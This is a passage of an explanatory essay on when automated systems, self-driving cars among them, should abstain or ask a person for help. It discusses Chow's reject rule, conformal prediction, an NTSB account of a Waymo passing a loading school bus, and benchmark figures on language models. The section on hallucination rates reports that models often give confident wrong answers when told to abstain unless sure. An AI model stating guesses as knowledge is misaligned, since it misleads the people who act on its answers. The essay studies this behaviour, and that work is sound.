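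The cameras on Austin's school buses already record vehicles that pass illegally, so they could supply some of this data without Waymo's help. If the district also counted the vehicles that stopped, it could calculate how often Waymo's cars and human drivers each pass the same buses illegally, and whether Waymo's rate changed after each update. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers improperly pass school buses before deciding on the 2025 recall, so the company evidently considers the comparison relevant.

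## What can a system do when it does not recognise the case?

If driverless cars rely on people for help, as Koopman proposes, they can handle a traffic break without understanding it. The car only has to stay behind the police and ask what to do. To use this fallback, a system has to detect that it may not have the right answer, and then abstain. A chatbot can abstain by saying "I don't know", but a moving car has to stop, ask for help or do something that is safe in nearly any circumstances. The last option is hard because slowing down isn't enough in deep water and stopping is dangerous on a railway crossing.

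### When to answer and when to ask

In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out when abstaining is worth its cost. Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1 and abstaining costs c. If the system's best answer has probability p of being right, answering costs 1 − p on average, while abstaining always costs c. So the system should answer only if

p ≥ 1 − c.

If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of c = 0.1, the system should answer when it has at least a 90 per cent chance of being right. At 95 per cent, the expected loss from answering is 0.05, half the loss from abstaining. At 70 per cent it is 0.3, so the system should abstain. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the system doesn't need the exact probability, only whether it is above or below the threshold.

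In the near match, the green light is for the next lane and the car's own light is red. Suppose the system is 97 per cent confident that it may go. Under Chow's rule, the expected loss from going is only 0.03, so the car drives through the red light and the actual loss is 1.

Chow's rule can fail on near matches because the system is poorly calibrated, meaning that the 97 per cent is inaccurate. Chow assumed that the true probabilities were known, and *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites later work showing that his rule does poorly when the estimates are far off. But the rule can also fail on near matches when the system is perfectly calibrated. Suppose the system is 97 per cent confident on 10,000 approaches and right on 9,700 of them. All 300 mistakes could be near matches. Answering every time incurs a total penalty of 300, and asking every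 time would incur 1,000, so the rule is correct to answer if the system has only the confidence score. To do better, the system needs other information that separates the 300 from the rest.

*A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) restates a more general version of the rule, in which the system abstains whenever the expected loss from answering is at least c, the cost of abstaining. This version allows for mistakes that do different amounts of harm. If driving past an officer's raised hand costs $100,000 on average and a call to a remote assistant costs $1, the car should call whenever the chance of that mistake is 1 in 100,000 or more. A car that was 97 per cent confident would call, but so would one that was 99.99 per cent confident, which could mean a call at almost every junction. With stakes this high, the rule is useful only if the system can tell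 a risk of 1 in 10,000 from one below 1 in 100,000.

### Noticing that a case is unfamiliar

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to abstain. In an ambiguous case, the system has seen plenty of similar examples but they don't settle the answer, as with the people in police jackets who may or may not be officers. In a novel case, such as the sinkhole, the system has seen nothing similar.

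The easiest warning sign to use is the system's own confidence. If it gives its best answer a probability of only 55 per cent, it should probably request help. This works fairly well for ambiguous cases but is less reliable for novel ones, because a standard classifier has to divide 100 per cent among the answers it was trained to give. A network whose only outputs are "go" and "stop" has no output for a scene unlike anything in its training data, so it may give "go" a probability of 99 per cent when there is a green light above a sinkhole.

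Another method measures how far a new scene is from the training scenes. A network turns each scene into a long list of numbers, its internal representation, and engineers can calculate the distance between these lists. They usually set the alarm threshold using ordinary scenes, for example at the distance that 99 per cent of them fall within. A sinkhole might lie well beyond that threshold. But if the network has learned to ignore the texture of the road surface, a hole may produce nearly the same numbers as a patch of new asphalt. Distance is also of little use for near matches, which are close to familiar scenes by definition.

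Engineers can also train several networks from different random starting points and compare their answers. The answers should match where the training data determine them and may differ elsewhere, as they did when Corkery and colleagues tested their networks on invented verbs. But networks trained on the same data can share a mistake. A hundred of Marcus's networks trained on even numbers would probably have given the same wrong answer for an odd number.

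Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when unfamiliar cases are rare. Suppose one case in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95 per cent of those while flagging 1 per cent of ordinary ones. In a million cases it will raise 95 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so a person checking the alarms will find an unfamiliar case about once in every hundred.

### Guarantees that hold on average

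Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and other researchers developed from the 1990s onwards, lets a system give a list of answers instead of one, with a mathematical guarantee that the list will include the right answer at least, say, 99 per cent of the time. A self-driving car can go if the list contains only "go", but should request a human decision if it contains both "go" and "stop".

The guarantee comes from calibration cases that the system has not trained on. Suppose a company sets aside 999 approaches. For each one, it records the probability that the system gave to the right action, then finds the value that 990 of the 999 probabilities reached. Say this is 15 per cent. On a new approach, the system lists every action to which it gives a probability of at least 15 per cent.

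This works for much the same reason as the Good-Turing estimate. Suppose all 1,000 approaches are ranked by the probability the network gave to the right action. If the new approach comes from the same source as the other 999, it is equally likely to have any rank. It therefore has a 990 in 1,000 chance of being in the top 990, in which case the right action is on the list. This is true regardless of how the network works or whether its confidence is accurate. However, a poor network will produce longer lists, and a list of every possible action is useless even though it always includes the right one.

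But the 99 per cent is an average over all cases. If officers stop traffic at one approach in 100,000, the lists could leave out "stop" every time and the guarantee would still hold. The guarantee doesn't help with the near match either. A system that gives "go" 97 per cent and "stop" 3 per cent will list only "go", and the mistake will count among the 1 per cent that the guarantee allows.

A company can calibrate separately for officers, but it needs enough recordings of them. With n calibration cases, the highest rate it can guarantee without listing every possible answer is n/(n + 1). Ten recordings therefore support a guarantee of about 91 per cent, and 99 per cent would take 99 recordings. The 91 per cent is an average over the different sets of ten that the company might have collected. There is about an 11 per cent chance that its particular ten will give lists that contain the right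 answer less than 80 per cent of the time. The company also can't train on the recordings it uses for calibration, so if it has only ten, calibrating with all of them leaves none for training.

The new cases also have to resemble the calibration cases. If a city posts officers at one junction in five for a festival, and the lists leave out "stop" at every one of those junctions, the share of correct lists drops from 99 per cent to about 79. Conformal prediction therefore handles ordinary uncertainty well but protects much less against outliers, which are either too rare to affect the average or missing from the calibration data.

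### How often language models guess

There are good recent figures on how often language models recognise the limits of their knowledge. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced a test of 6,000 difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. They work for Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. The models can't search the web or use other tools, and they are told to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. Another model grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

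The test's "hallucination rate" is

incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted).

The rate therefore measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a fully correct one, not the share of all its answers that are wrong. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 was 59 per cent at its highest reasoning effort. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

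These rates measure guessing imperfectly, because a model may be sure of a wrong answer. A lucky guess also counts as knowledge and drops out of the calculation. Two models' rates describe different sets of questions, because a model that knows more is left with harder ones.

The hallucination rate also depends on the version of the test. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put that model's rate at 15 per cent. A month later it was 4 per cent on a new version. The firm had removed some questions, added others and revised those that were ambiguous or wrong (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so some of Argon's earlier "hallucinations" may have been due to faulty questions. Comparisons within one version are safer. On the old version, the rate fell from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra with no loss of accuracy (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so models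 can learn to abstain more often without giving fewer correct answers.

Whether a low rate makes a model better depends on the cost of abstaining. The firm's net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly. A wrong answer lowers the score as much as a right one raises it, so a model gains by answering whenever it is more than 50 per cent sure, which is Chow's rule with c = 0.5. The table includes Claude Fable 5.2, which has the highest net score on the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The last two columns apply Chow's costs to 100 questions, counting partial answers as abstentions. A tilde marks figures calculated from the published ones.

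| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Cost if c = 0.1 | Cost if c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | ~12% | ~57% | ~13 | ~17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | ~65% | ~17% | 50% | ~19 | ~26 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | ~5% | 11% | ~8 | ~23 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | ~2% | 4% | ~7 | ~27 |

If the penalty for abstaining is half the penalty for a mistake, Fable is easily the best of the four and Argon the worst. If it is a tenth, Argon comes first. Fable overtakes Carbon when this ratio is roughly a quarter. Fable would be the better choice for someone who wants ideas to check, but someone who will act on the answers without checking them might prefer one of the Gemini models.

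Jackson and colleagues note that a model that abstained on every question would have had a net score of 0 and come fourth among the 36 models they first tested, because only three scored above zero. GPT-5 had one of the two highest accuracies, 39 per cent, but gave a wrong answer to 81 per cent of the questions it didn't get right.

Abstaining is less of a drawback if the model can do something else with the question. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a model with modest knowledge but a low hallucination rate may suit systems that can look things up, because it can recognise which questions need a search. Their example is Claude 4.5 Haiku, which answered only 16 per cent of questions correctly but had a hallucination rate of 26 per cent. When such a model abstains, the system only has to run a search, at least for facts that somebody has written down.

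### A question about a school bus

A car can't look up whether a particular bus is loading children, but it can send the question to a person. A car did this in Austin on 12 January 2026, a month after Waymo's school-bus recall. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

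At about 7:55 a.m., in clear, dry weather, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right lane to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. The street has no central divider, so drivers in both directions had to stop. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, another car passed in the lane to its right. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove on past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them with human drivers, and nobody crashed.

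Until the answer arrived, the car had done everything a fallback should do. It had stopped, was uncertain, and had sent the right question to a person. The NTSB was still investigating the cause when it published this account, which doesn't explain why the assistant said no. Asking made the outcome worse, because the car would have been fine if it had stayed where it was.

Chow's rule uses a fixed penalty for abstaining, but when abstaining means asking a person, the penalty includes that person's mistakes. If the delay from a call adds a penalty of 0.02 and the assistant is wrong 5 per cent of the time, c is 0.07, and the car should decide without calling when it is at least 93 per cent sure. If the assistant is wrong more often than the car would be on the cases the car refers, having an assistant is worse than having none.

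A mistaken "No" can also do much more harm than a mistaken "Yes". The "No" sent the car past a bus that was picking up children, while a mistaken "Yes" would have kept it waiting a little longer. Waymo could require a second person to confirm any answer that releases a car from a stop. If each assistant was wrong 2 per cent of the time and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong once in 2,500 cases. Their mistakes would be less independent if both watched the same unclear video, but the extra wait would still do little harm.

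The five human drivers don't excuse the Waymo, but they show that people are an imperfect standard to fall back on. They also weaken the case for copying the surrounding traffic by default, since doing so on East Oltorf Street that morning would have taken the car past the bus.

### People who seldom practise

In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a deeper problem with handing over to people. Designers automate a job partly because they think human operators are unreliable, but they leave the operators the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate. The operators then have to take over in the most difficult situations, with skills that have faded because the machine does the routine work.

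Operators who take over from an automated system start at a disadvantage. Someone who has been controlling a plant by hand knows what it has been doing for the past hour, while someone called in by an alarm has to work this out during the emergency. Asking operators to watch constantly doesn't solve the problem, because people are bad at staying alert when almost nothing happens. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

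Her argument fits the driver of a partly automated car very well. It fits remote assistants less well, because they get plenty of practice answering questions from many cars. But most of that practice may be on easy questions. If 99 of every 100 calls are false alarms, an assistant may come to expect the harmless answer, much as a network trained on averages comes to predict it. There is no evidence yet that this happened in Austin. An assistant also has only a few seconds to understand, from a video feed, a street that the car has been driving along for some time.

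Bainbridge suggested letting operators take manual control briefly in each shift, or giving them regular practice on a simulator. A company could mix recorded scenes of stopped school buses into its assistants' ordinary work and check the answers, which would also measure how often they are wrong. But Bainbridge recognised that nobody can simulate a fault they haven't thought of. Simulator practice will help assistants with known rare cases, but for cases nobody foresaw they need a general understanding of what buses, police and road crews are doing, and enough time to use it.

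### The cost of caution

It is easy to make a system safer by having it abstain more often, but a system that abstains too often is useless. Suppose a fleet has 4,000 cars on the road, each car asks for help once an hour, and each request takes an assistant one minute. The company needs about 67 assistants working without a break. If it lowers the threshold so that the cars ask ten times as often, it needs about 670. It would probably be tempted to hurry the assistants, which would raise their error rate and therefore c.

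Requests can also arrive all at once. A power cut that puts out a city's traffic lights could leave hundreds of cars waiting for answers, and a car waiting in a junction may be blocking an ambulance. On a freeway, a stopped car can cause a crash. If stopping there is half as dangerous as the mistake the car is trying to avoid, c is 0.5, and under Chow's rule the car should keep driving even when it is only 50 per cent sure. Abstention is most useful where waiting does little harm and someone reliable can answer. Waiting did little harm for a car stopped beside a school bus, but a car travelling at 65 miles per hour towards something it can't identify may have no time to ask. The best option then is a default that works without knowing what the thing is.
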